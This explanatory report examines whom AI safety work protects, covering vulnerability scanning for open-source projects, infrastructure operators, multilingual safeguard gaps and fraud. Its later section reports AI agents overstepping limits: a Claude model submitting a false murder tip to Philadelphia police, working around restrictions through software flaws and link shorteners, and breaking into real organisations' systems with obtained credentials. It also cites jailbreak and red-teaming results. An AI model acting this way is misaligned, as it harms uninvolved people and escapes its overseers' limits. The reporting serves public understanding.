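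Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were real but of low severity. Stenberg had to read all 34 to learn that most of them did not matter. Results from one project can't show how the scanner performs in general, and the testers had looked only at findings rated serious.

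The free service also favours projects that are already coping. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) limits it to established projects that are important to security, and recommends it to those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is reasonable because sending more reports to an overwhelmed volunteer could delay urgent repairs. But this approach leaves out many of the projects that most need help, along with the people who rely on them.

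Paying maintainers for their time would address this more directly than running more scans. Most of Anthropic's support has come as credits (up to $100 million at the launch and another $35 million for open-source security in August), compared with $4 million in cash donations. Credits help by paying for a model to draft patches, but someone who knows the software still has to check them. The Hacker News cites research by the companies 1Password and Veracode that found AI-written patches can introduce new security problems.

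### Is the head start worth having?

The case for giving defenders a head start depends on the alternatives. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without adequate safeguards, attackers could have started looking for flaws on the same day as defenders. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as they have a working exploit, while defenders have to wait for a patch and install it. Withholding the model from everyone, including defenders, would have left existing flaws in place for the next developer's model to find. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

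That period begins in December, and an open-weight model had already outscored Anthropic's June public model on a broad test of ability, though not on a test of hacking. Defenders' head start on the flaws that Mythos could find in April may therefore be nearly over. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other signatories published an open letter in August urging governments and technology companies to act now.

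A common objection is that large firms gain first. Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase could search their own systems for flaws months before a small bank or a foreign hospital could. In June, an American export directive interrupted members' access and briefly left American organisations ahead of everyone else. Members also gained a commercial advantage, since a company that has repaired its products can sell them as safer.

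Part of this advantage is hard to avoid if the aim is to protect the public. A clinic with its own copy of Mythos could not repair Windows, because only Microsoft can change Windows for all its users. Giving Microsoft the model first may well protect the clinic sooner than giving it to the clinic. This argument applies only to shared software whose maker is a member of Glasswing and still supports it. Nobody in Glasswing has a reason to examine a clinic's custom booking system or a program whose maker is not a member, so the number of organisations with access matters most for software of that kind.

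By October, Anthropic itself was cautious about Glasswing's results, writing in its announcement of a longer-term security effort that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" (Anthropic, 2026). The programme has clearly protected people outside it in some cases, such as through the early repair to Linux. For the great majority of the flaws, protection still depends on work that Anthropic does not control.

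### Operators who cannot install the fix

Many of the organisations that keep people alive are cyber-poor, meaning they lack the incentives, information or resources to defend against cyberattacks. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit think tank, uses the term for small and rural water utilities, county hospitals and similar operators. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) stresses that these operators may have excellent engineers who know how to keep a plant running, but almost nobody who works on computer security.

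The usual advice to patch faster is often useless to operators of old industrial equipment. A water plant may run its pumps with a 30-year-old controller from a company that no longer exists, so there is nobody to write a patch. Scanning the network for flaws can permanently disable such a controller, even if the same scan would be harmless in an office. If a patch exists, the operator may have to stop the pumps to install it, and a town can go without water for only a few hours before people are at risk.

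Anthropic has tried to reach these operators through intermediaries. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, launched on 8 October, gives firms that already protect infrastructure, including Accenture, Dragos and Rockwell Automation, models, engineers and threat research. The company told Johnson's publication, CyberScoop, that it had offered models and technical support to more than half of the American states. It also acknowledged that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

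Working through these firms makes sense because they know the equipment and small utilities don't have to learn to use a frontier model. But a utility benefits only if it is a customer of one of these firms. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, adds that it is unclear how the firms will test and install fixes without disrupting service, and that Anthropic did not specify who would pay for the computing. If the firms pass that cost on, the poorest operators will get help last.

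### The Fragile Foundations Sprint

On 3 September, the Institute for Security and Technology began a 100-day civil society response for cyber-poor operators. Its *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) focuses on services whose failure could quickly injure or kill people: electricity, water, medical care, public safety, emergency management, food, rail, pipelines and communications. It selected these from a US government list of 55 critical functions. About 100 people joined the opening call, and the organisers asked volunteers for one or two hours a week.

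The volunteers divide the work among five groups:

- **Consequences analysis** examines which failures would do the most harm and how one would cause others, as when a power cut stops a water plant.
- **Sector engagement** identifies the equipment suppliers and service companies that small operators depend on, and asks what those companies could do for them.
- **Pragmatic guidance** writes advice without jargon, including questions for operators to put to their suppliers and insurers.
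- **Novel mitigation analysis** assesses unconventional proposals, such as patching equipment without its owner's consent, for whether they are lawful, ethical, safe and fast enough.
- **Policy and incentives design** looks at why operators do not or cannot protect themselves, and what lawmakers could change.

Much of the work is engineering rather than software. Most security advice comes from large companies that worry about stolen data, whereas a water utility's first need is to keep the water safe and flowing. A utility that can't protect a pump controller may be able to disconnect it from the internet and send somebody to operate it by hand. The institute suggests that operators practise with a "Day Without Internet", when staff run the plant manually and find out what stops working.

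Disconnecting a controller stops attackers on the internet from reaching any of its flaws, an advantage over patching that the 1,000-flaw example leaves out. A utility that installs a tenth of the patches remains open to the other flaws, including any that nobody has found. Disconnection is still incomplete protection, because somebody could bring in malicious software on a laptop or a memory stick. The utility also loses remote control, which can be expensive for a district with one part-time operator and pumps an hour's drive apart.

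Some of the other ideas are more obviously dangerous. A program called BrickerBot once disabled insecure devices across the internet so that criminals could not use them, without accounting for medical devices that run the same software. A public subsidy to replace equipment that no longer gets patches would be safer. The institute compares this to paying drivers to scrap old cars. However, a subsidy would cost far more than advice, and a volunteer project that recommended one could not fund it.

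The sprint ends on 10 December 2026, when its guidance, a map of the most serious risks, a framework for judging new defences and a final report are due. Its effect will depend on how many operators act on this work, and the institute considers operators unlikely to use AI-powered defences. Although the list of services is American, much of the advice should be useful elsewhere. A water utility in Kenya could follow the same instructions to operate for a day without the internet, and would not need a subscription to a frontier model or approval from Anthropic or the US government.

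## Are safeguards weaker on cheaper models and in languages other than English?

Safeguards are weakest when people use small open-weight models in languages other than English. Someone who uses one in Somali may get much less protection than someone who uses a leading model in English. Recent closed models from the leading developers, including some of the cheapest, handle harmful requests almost as well in other languages as in English. Small open-weight models often do far worse outside English, and they suit people with little money or no reliable internet connection.

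### Why safeguards may not carry over

Developers build safeguards in stages, and each stage can favour English. A model first learns from a huge amount of text, very little of which is in languages such as Wolof or Telugu. The developer then trains it on examples of requests to answer and to refuse. According to *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026), developers of earlier models largely added other languages late in training, as an afterthought. The paper also warns that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are common where computing power is scarce, are at greater risk of giving harmful or culturally insensitive answers.

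*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal signals still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in languages with little training text. The signals were weaker than in English, and the models often answered the harmful requests anyway. If this holds generally, developers may be able to strengthen refusals without teaching a model from scratch which requests are harmful in every language.

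Many services add a filter, a separate program that checks requests or answers. François and colleagues note that most closed models come with filters, whereas people who build on open-weight models have to add their own. The ready-made filters work poorly in African languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Nearly half of the filters scored 53% or less on a measure where random guessing would score about 50%. Some, such as Meta's Llama Guard, mainly missed harmful prompts, while others mainly flagged harmless ones. A clinic that installed one of the oversensitive filters could block its patients' ordinary questions.

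Some harms are also hard for outsiders to recognise. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) uses test questions about caste, religion and politics in South Asia. Answers to a question about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes counted as unsafe in English and Hindi, but as safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. A test team that knew nothing about caste would probably not have included this question.

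### Harmful answers, needless refusals and errors

Many safety tests simply count refusals. This works badly when a model can barely write the language, as Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, shows with four small open-weight models. Dahir, an independent researcher and native Somali speaker, gave each model the same 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali. Added together, the results were:

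| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 379 | 21 | 0 |
| Somali | 97 | 30 | 273 |

Refusals fell by about three-quarters, but harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. Most of the Somali answers were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Only nine of the 30 harmful answers were coherent passages in Somali. All nine came from Gemma-2-9B, which wrote the best Somali of the models and also refused far more of the Somali requests than the others did.

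Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali prompts. Aya-23-8B refused 34% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B refused none but gave a helpful answer to only 2%. Gemma-2-9B was the most helpful, with helpful answers to 32%. For most Somali speakers, the most common problem with these models would be that they don't give helpful answers.

A useless answer can be safe or unsafe, depending on whom the safeguard should protect. If a fraudster asks for a convincing letter and gets gibberish, the intended victim is about as safe as if the model had refused. But someone who writes about suicide needs a clear reply that directs them to help, and gibberish doesn't give them one. Azime and colleagues call such useless answers "incidental non-assistance" and warn that they can make a model look safer than it is. Any protection they provide also disappears as the model's language improves.

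The same model can also help people differently depending on their language. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which Claude questioned assumptions and corrected details more in English and Russian, and was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that in Indonesian, Claude carried out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. The study did not measure harm, and users may prefer a warmer reply. Still, a Hindi speaker with a mistaken belief about a medicine could get less correction than an English speaker, and counting refusals would not reveal the difference.

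### What the larger tests found

The broadest official exercise was a joint test by government AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the models in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Human raters judged whether each answer was both safe and relevant.

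On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Most languages were slightly behind English, by no more than about 10 to 15 points. With an 11-point gap between the models, a user's choice of model could matter as much as the language they wrote in. In some categories of harm, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in Swahili.

On questions about private information, English was less safe than the best other language, by about 8 points on one model and 14 on the other. Jailbreak results were the weakest, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. A shortage of training data can't fully explain this, because Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text. Small differences are unreliable because most languages had few raters and only one run of the test.

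Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's test was larger but relied more on automated judging. They gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages and collected 60,000 answers. Of these, 50.5% were safe, 18.7% were unsafe, 18.4% were refusals and 12.4% were ambiguous. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, so some of the refusals were probably unnecessary.

In the study, all 12 versions of a prompt got the same safety label only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict, because a single different label counts as disagreement. If each version independently had an 84% chance of getting the usual label, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time (0.84^12). Some of the inconsistency may also come from the automated judge, which agreed only moderately well with human raters. The models were inconsistent, but a typical pair of languages would have agreed much more often than 12.8% of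 the time.

Safeguards work better on newer models. In late 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026). In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated another older multilingual test on 13 more recent models, with 81,900 answers in ten languages. The models gave unsafe answers 22.2% of the time in languages with a lot of training text, such as English and Chinese, and 24.5% of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Seven of the models were slightly safer in those three languages.

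Lee and colleagues at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute also compared English with Korean. When they made short, direct requests for harmful help, closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open-weight models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often. The closed models' lower rate in Korean may partly reflect general caution, since some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean. Korean speakers may therefore get worse service along with the extra safety.

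### How an average hides a gap

Suppose 90% of a model's prompts are in English and 10% are in another language, and the model gives harmful answers to 1% of the English prompts and 8% of the others. Out of 10,000 prompts, it gives 90 harmful answers in English and 80 in the other language, for an average rate of 1.7%. The average looks close to the English rate, although speakers of the other language face eight times the risk per prompt that English speakers do.

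The average can also give a developer the wrong incentive. Halving the English rate would lower the average to 1.25%, while halving the other language's rate would lower it only to 1.3%. A developer that cared only about the average would work on English first, where users are already much safer.

Overall figures in published results can also hide differences between models. Lee and colleagues' overall gap of 2.3 points combines differences of less than one point for the models from OpenAI and Anthropic with 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. They mark Mistral's difference as statistically significant, but not Llama's. Someone who read only the overall figure might conclude that the small Llama was safe to use in Swahili.

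An average can also hide a difference between a cheap model and an expensive one. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) scored models from 0 for full compliance with a harmful request to 1 for a refusal. In English, Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.63. Across equal numbers of English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts, Flash scored 0.53 and Pro 0.60, which implies averages of about 0.49 and 0.59 outside English. A buyer who tested both models only in English would see no safety reason to pay more for Pro, but its safety might be worth the extra money to a customer in Brazil.

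### Cheaper models and better ones

Comparing models from the same developer gives a better idea of how much less protection a cheaper model offers, because the company's policies and experience are similar. In their African-language test, Azime and colleagues used an AI judge to score how well each model handled safe and unsafe prompts. A low score can reflect a harmful answer, a needless refusal or an unusable reply.

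| Model | Type | English | African languages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed, low-cost | 98.8 | 96.7 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS 20B | Open-weight | 66.9 | 47.1 | 19.8 |
| Google Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed, low-cost | 87.8 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Google Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 87.5 | 68.5 | 19.0 |
| Google Gemma 4 E4B | Open-weight, small | 82.2 | 46.3 | 35.9 |
| Meta Llama 3.1 8B | Open-weight, small | 76.0 | 32.2 | 43.8 |

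Google's three models score within six points of each other in English but are 36 points apart in African languages. In English-only tests, the small Gemma would look like a reasonable substitute for Flash. Luna scored so high that OpenAI's best model could hardly have done much better, but the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is from the same family and may have favoured Luna's style.

A cheaper model does not necessarily have weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Luna as the lowest-cost model in the series. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI treats both Luna and the flagship Sol as highly capable in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and gives them the same set of safeguards. This matters to people who use neither model, since an attacker should face the same barriers on Luna as on Sol.

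Other developers protect their best models more heavily. In Naphade and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got perfect scores only because filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 0.89 on its own behaviour, the highest of the 12 models that answered. The test can't show whether Opus would have behaved better than Haiku without the filter. It also gives a perfect score for refusing everything, including requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine, where a careful answer may be safer than none.

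Cheaper models are often older, so their users may wait longer for improvements. When Claude Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's best public model, the company still listed Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, as its most recent small model. OpenAI reported that its newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's scores don't show how often users encounter this difference, because its tests use deliberately difficult cases and leave out the filters that normally accompany the model.

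A less capable model can still be safer, because it may be unable to help with a biological weapon even if it doesn't refuse, and it can do less damage when it acts on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, says that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier and poses very low risk from misaligned behaviour. But the company rated this risk higher than for earlier Sonnet models. As cheap models become more capable, developers can rely less on the models' weakness as a safeguard.

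A model's low capability mostly protects people other than its users. A small model that can't design a weapon can still give a false answer about a drug dose or agree with someone's delusions, and these errors harm the person who couldn't get a better model.

### What local groups add

Many of AfriGuard's authors are affiliated with Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers in African languages. The team consulted two specialists in African AI governance about which harms to include. For each language, three native speakers checked whether the test scenarios were realistic and true to local life, and three labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe. But an AI model wrote the scenarios in English, and Google's software translated them before people corrected the results. Questions that Hausa speakers wrote from scratch might reveal other problems.

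Local raters also catch mistakes by automated judges. In the institutes' joint test, the AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, which the judge marked acceptable. Raters also noticed that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to be indirect, because a blunt refusal would be impolite. A figure may mean little if no native speaker has checked the answers behind it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that 24% of answers to one set of Yoruba prompts were unsafe, but this was six answers out of 25, and no Yoruba speaker had checked them.

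Civil society groups have also helped find failures directly. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, describes a red-teaming challenge that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with a Singapore government agency across the Asia-Pacific region in late 2024. In red-teaming, people deliberately look for a model's failures.

Some of this work also produces tools. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters that performed competitively with models up to 30 times its size, so a small organisation could run it cheaply. They also used their data to retrain Tiny Aya Earth, a small open-weight model from Cohere. Its score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. The remaining gap on small models is therefore at least partly due to limited effort and money, rather than a fixed limit set by their size.

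There is less evidence that developers have used such work in the models they release. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, cites the institutes' joint test in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) and acknowledges that safety training can be less effective in languages other than English. Developers have therefore at least noticed the results, but the citation does not show that any company changed a model. The improvement since 2023 may owe more to the companies' own training than to outside tests.

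AfriGuard appeared in October 2026, too recently to have had much influence. It has some links to developers, including support from Google's charitable arm and a co-author at Cohere's research lab. Its data are public, so a company can train on them without telling anyone. That would probably raise its model's AfriGuard score, but speakers of the languages would need to write new questions to find out whether the model had become safer for them.

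## What does safety work do for people who use no AI?

When a criminal, a government office or somebody else's software agent uses AI, it can affect people who never use it themselves. They haven't agreed to any terms of service, and they may never learn that AI was involved. How much safety work can do for them depends on the kind of harm. AI developers can do a lot about the behaviour of their own agents, less about fraud, and very little about a welfare office that runs its own software.

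### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

Preventing an AI-enabled epidemic or the escape of a dangerous model is a public good, so it protects people who use no AI along with everyone else. The poorest people probably gain the most, since a village without a clinic has fewer ways to survive an epidemic.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added measures to keep people from using the model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also strengthened its security against theft of the model's weights (parameters), because a thief could remove the other safeguards. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these measures, and it called them precautionary.

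The equivalent work on loss of control looks for signs that a model might act against its developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) examines sabotage by the company's own models. Its alignment assessment found limited, context-dependent misalignment but no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. This is somewhat reassuring, though the company was assessing its own products.

Nobody can count the catastrophes that such work has prevented. When no attack happens, a safeguard may have stopped it, the attacker may have lacked a laboratory, or nobody may have tried. The case for this work therefore rests on estimates of risk, whereas there are at least some figures on the harm from fraud.

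### Fraud and fake images

Fraudsters use AI to create fake social media profiles, cloned voices, identity documents and videos, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). A phone call using a cloned voice can deceive a grandmother who has never been online.

The FBI first counted AI-related complaints separately in its figures for 2025. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all internet crime reported to the FBI that year. SecureWorld describes the total as a minimum. Many victims don't report fraud, and many who do couldn't have known that AI wrote the messages.

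beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimated the true cost of AI-enabled fraud in 2025 at $6.3 billion. The federation's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have corrected for unreported crime but not for AI that victims failed to notice. Even $6.3 billion may therefore be too low.

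Older people lose the most money to internet crime in general. Americans aged 60 and over reported losses of $7.7 billion to the FBI in 2025, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That was 37% of the total, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their 30s and 40s. The Federal Trade Commission, which collects its own reports, recorded about $3 billion in losses reported by older people in 2025, five times the 2020 level (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*).

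These age figures cover all fraud, so it is only a reasonable guess that AI-enabled fraud follows the same pattern. Dollar totals also give the most weight to people with savings. An $800 loss barely changes the national total, but it may leave a family unable to pay the rent.

A developer can train its model not to imitate a real person's voice, and can close the accounts of people who run scams. But writing a persuasive message takes much less ability than designing a weapon, so open-weight models a year or two behind the frontier are probably good enough for most scams. Measures that protect the victim directly work whichever model the fraudster used. For example, if a bank delays large transfers to new accounts by a day, a grandmother who gets a call from someone imitating her grandson has time to ring him.

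Similarly, someone who makes fake sexual images with an open-weight model usually still needs a website to publish them on. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) links to coverage of a peer-reviewed study of 88 sites that hosted such images. Five companies, led by Cloudflare, provided most of the sites' infrastructure. A few firms could therefore disrupt many of the sites, although Google said it could not investigate without the specific domains.

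Platforms do not always act on fakes they know about. In September 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ordered Facebook to remove two AI-generated videos that Meta had left up. One gave a false account of a Scottish councillor's views on refugees, and the other mocked a young Muslim woman. The board called Meta's safeguards against deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate".

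### Automated decisions about welfare, policing and borders

People who claim benefits, live in heavily policed districts or cross borders usually can't avoid the software that the authorities use. CIVICUS argues in a 2026 report that AI in welfare, policing and border control contributes to discrimination against excluded groups and worsens inequality. The report includes a survey of 293 civil society organisations, but this claim draws on earlier work by Amnesty International and others.

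Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare system is a good test of what safety work can do here, because the city took the problem seriously. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes Smart Check, software meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers largely removed that difference by adjusting the weight of different cases in the training data. But when the city tried the software on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often instead, and the city abandoned the project.

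The tests stopped the city from adopting a flawed system, but they did not produce a fair one. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had opposed the project from an early stage, partly because it treated applicants as suspects, and no adjustment to the data could have resolved that objection.

An invented example shows why bias is only part of the problem. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants are cheating. The software flags 160 of them, along with 490 (5%) of the 9,800 honest claimants, so three-quarters of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. Suppose also that 2,000 of the honest claimants are migrants, and the software flags 200 (10%) of them. Migrants are then a fifth of the honest claimants but two-fifths of the people wrongly flagged. If the developers equalise the error rates at 5%, migrants are treated more fairly, but 490 honest people still face an investigation.

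Predictive policing software can be harder to test because its output affects the data used to judge it. If police send more patrols to a district because of a prediction, they record more offences there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used such systems. At borders, someone a system misjudges may have little time to appeal and no vote in the country that runs it.

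Most frontier safety work does not address these problems. A welfare department's scoring software is often a fairly simple statistical model, with no chatbot that could refuse a request. It helps to test the software for errors before and after launch, tell people that it was used in the decision, give them a human reviewer with the power to overrule it, and sometimes not build the system at all. These measures all count as AI safety in the broad sense, but most fall outside the narrower one.

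### AI agents on other people's systems

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for instance by visiting websites and filling in forms. If it makes a mistake, the website's owner may bear the consequences. This happened to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips from the public. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. Bot Mutiny notes that the page contained no description of the killer. The model also asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty. It sent the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

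Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid forms. The company later judged that Claude had probably been producing example content and had not been trying to deceive anyone, but a detective reading the tip could not have known that.

Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them nine days after that, on 7 October, while Anthropic says it was 8 October. Most of the delay therefore came from failing to notice the tip, and a rule requiring companies to report incidents within a day of discovery would have shortened it only slightly. The police had known nothing about the tip until then. They found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached homicide investigators.

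The department called the delay "unacceptable" and said the harmless outcome did not make the act less serious, because unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Only the spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time or directing suspicion at someone who lived on the street it named. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it.

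Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October along with several others. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and said it had notified each agency.

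Anthropic attributed most of the cases to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make this less likely. The company also shut down the test process that had sent the tip, added a validation step for future tests, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. New software blocked all the known cases when Anthropic tested it, but that is little evidence that it would block kinds of cases nobody has thought of yet.

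Cutting off a model's internet access is the clearest protection for outsiders, since without it the model can't send a tip to the police. This doesn't help once customers use the model, because they generally want an agent that can work on real websites. Protection then has to come from training, monitoring, and limits on what an agent may submit without a person's approval.

Other incidents were more serious. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case, a software package Claude had published was installed on 15 real systems within about an hour, and Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials. None of the organisations had noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

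Some of the harm came from safety work itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. The public has good reason to want governments to test for dangerous abilities, but the people affected by this test had not agreed to take part.

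Victims who don't notice an intrusion depend on the developer to find it and tell them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that scrutinises AI systems, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but argued it showed the need for independent verification. By contrast, when Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

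### Which harms should come first?

Safety researchers disagree about whether to concentrate on possible catastrophes or on harms like wrongful fraud investigations, which are already happening.

People who put catastrophe first often regard this as the fairest choice as well as the most important one. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement by leading researchers and company heads that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. On this view, preventing catastrophe comes first because a government can withdraw a biased welfare system and compensate the people it harmed, but nobody can compensate the dead. Prevention also helps the poorest people most, because they can't buy the protection against a pandemic that rich people may be able to. It protects them even if they have no internet access and no model works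 in their language.

Others reply that this reasoning has drawn effort away from people whom AI is harming now, and that talk of a future machine out of control distracts from the companies and agencies responsible. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues made this argument in a 2023 statement from the Distributed AI Research Institute, responding to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They described the risks in the letter as hypothetical and blamed present harms on the choices of the people and companies that deploy automated systems. Their examples included worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. CIVICUS similarly objects that a few governments and companies dominate discussions of AI governance.

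The first argument depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure. If a programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the programme saves 1,000 lives on average. If the true reduction is one in 10 million, it saves ten. An expert could defend either figure, whereas a welfare department can count the people it has wrongly investigated. This uncertainty makes any confident ranking hard to defend, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk, since the true figure could also be higher.

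A measure that benefits everyone may not be the fairest. Reducing everyone's risk of dying in a pandemic leaves a wrongly accused claimant just as badly off compared with her neighbours. Whether that is unfair depends on whether fairness means equal protection or help for those who are currently treated worst. Some present harms also can't be undone. A repayment two years later doesn't restore the home that a family lost when its benefits stopped.

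The second argument is weaker where it treats the severe risks as purely speculative. Models have already broken into real systems against their developers' wishes, a small version of what loss-of-control researchers had warned about. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but the Philadelphia police and the hacked companies were victims of the same kind of failure.

Several measures therefore serve both aims, while others serve mainly one.

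| Measure | Severe risks | Present harms to non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing help with biological weapons | Direct protection | Almost none |
| Securing model weights against theft | Keeps safeguards in place | Some, if thieves would use the model for fraud |
| Containing and monitoring agents | Direct protection | Direct protection, as in the Philadelphia case |
| Reporting incidents to those affected | Early warning of dangerous behaviour | Lets victims respond |
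| Testing welfare and policing systems for errors | Almost none | Direct protection |
| Bank delays and removal of fake images | Almost none | Direct protection |

The two aims compete most directly over skilled people. An evaluator who spends a year on biological weapons can't spend it on benefit claims, and the two jobs need different knowledge. The aims also compete over the scope of official work, as when the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* left out bias and privacy to concentrate on frontier risks. Welfare departments, banks and platforms could fund the work in the bottom two rows of the table. They have no reason to fund research on loss of control, so their spending on one aim need not mean less money for the other.

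It is unclear how spending on safety is divided among different harms, because developers rarely publish even the total. Research papers are easier to count. *AI Safety for Everyone* found a large body of work on practical problems in current systems, contrary to the impression that the field studies only distant catastrophes. However, much of that work makes models more robust or easier to interpret, which is different from studying how they affect people who claim welfare benefits. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities.

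Public concern about one kind of harm does not seem to displace concern about the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risks made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. However, in a March 2026 trial with 3,467 British adults, the research group Social Change Lab found that, of the AI harms it tested, reading about human extinction motivated people least to act and reading about environmental damage motivated them most.
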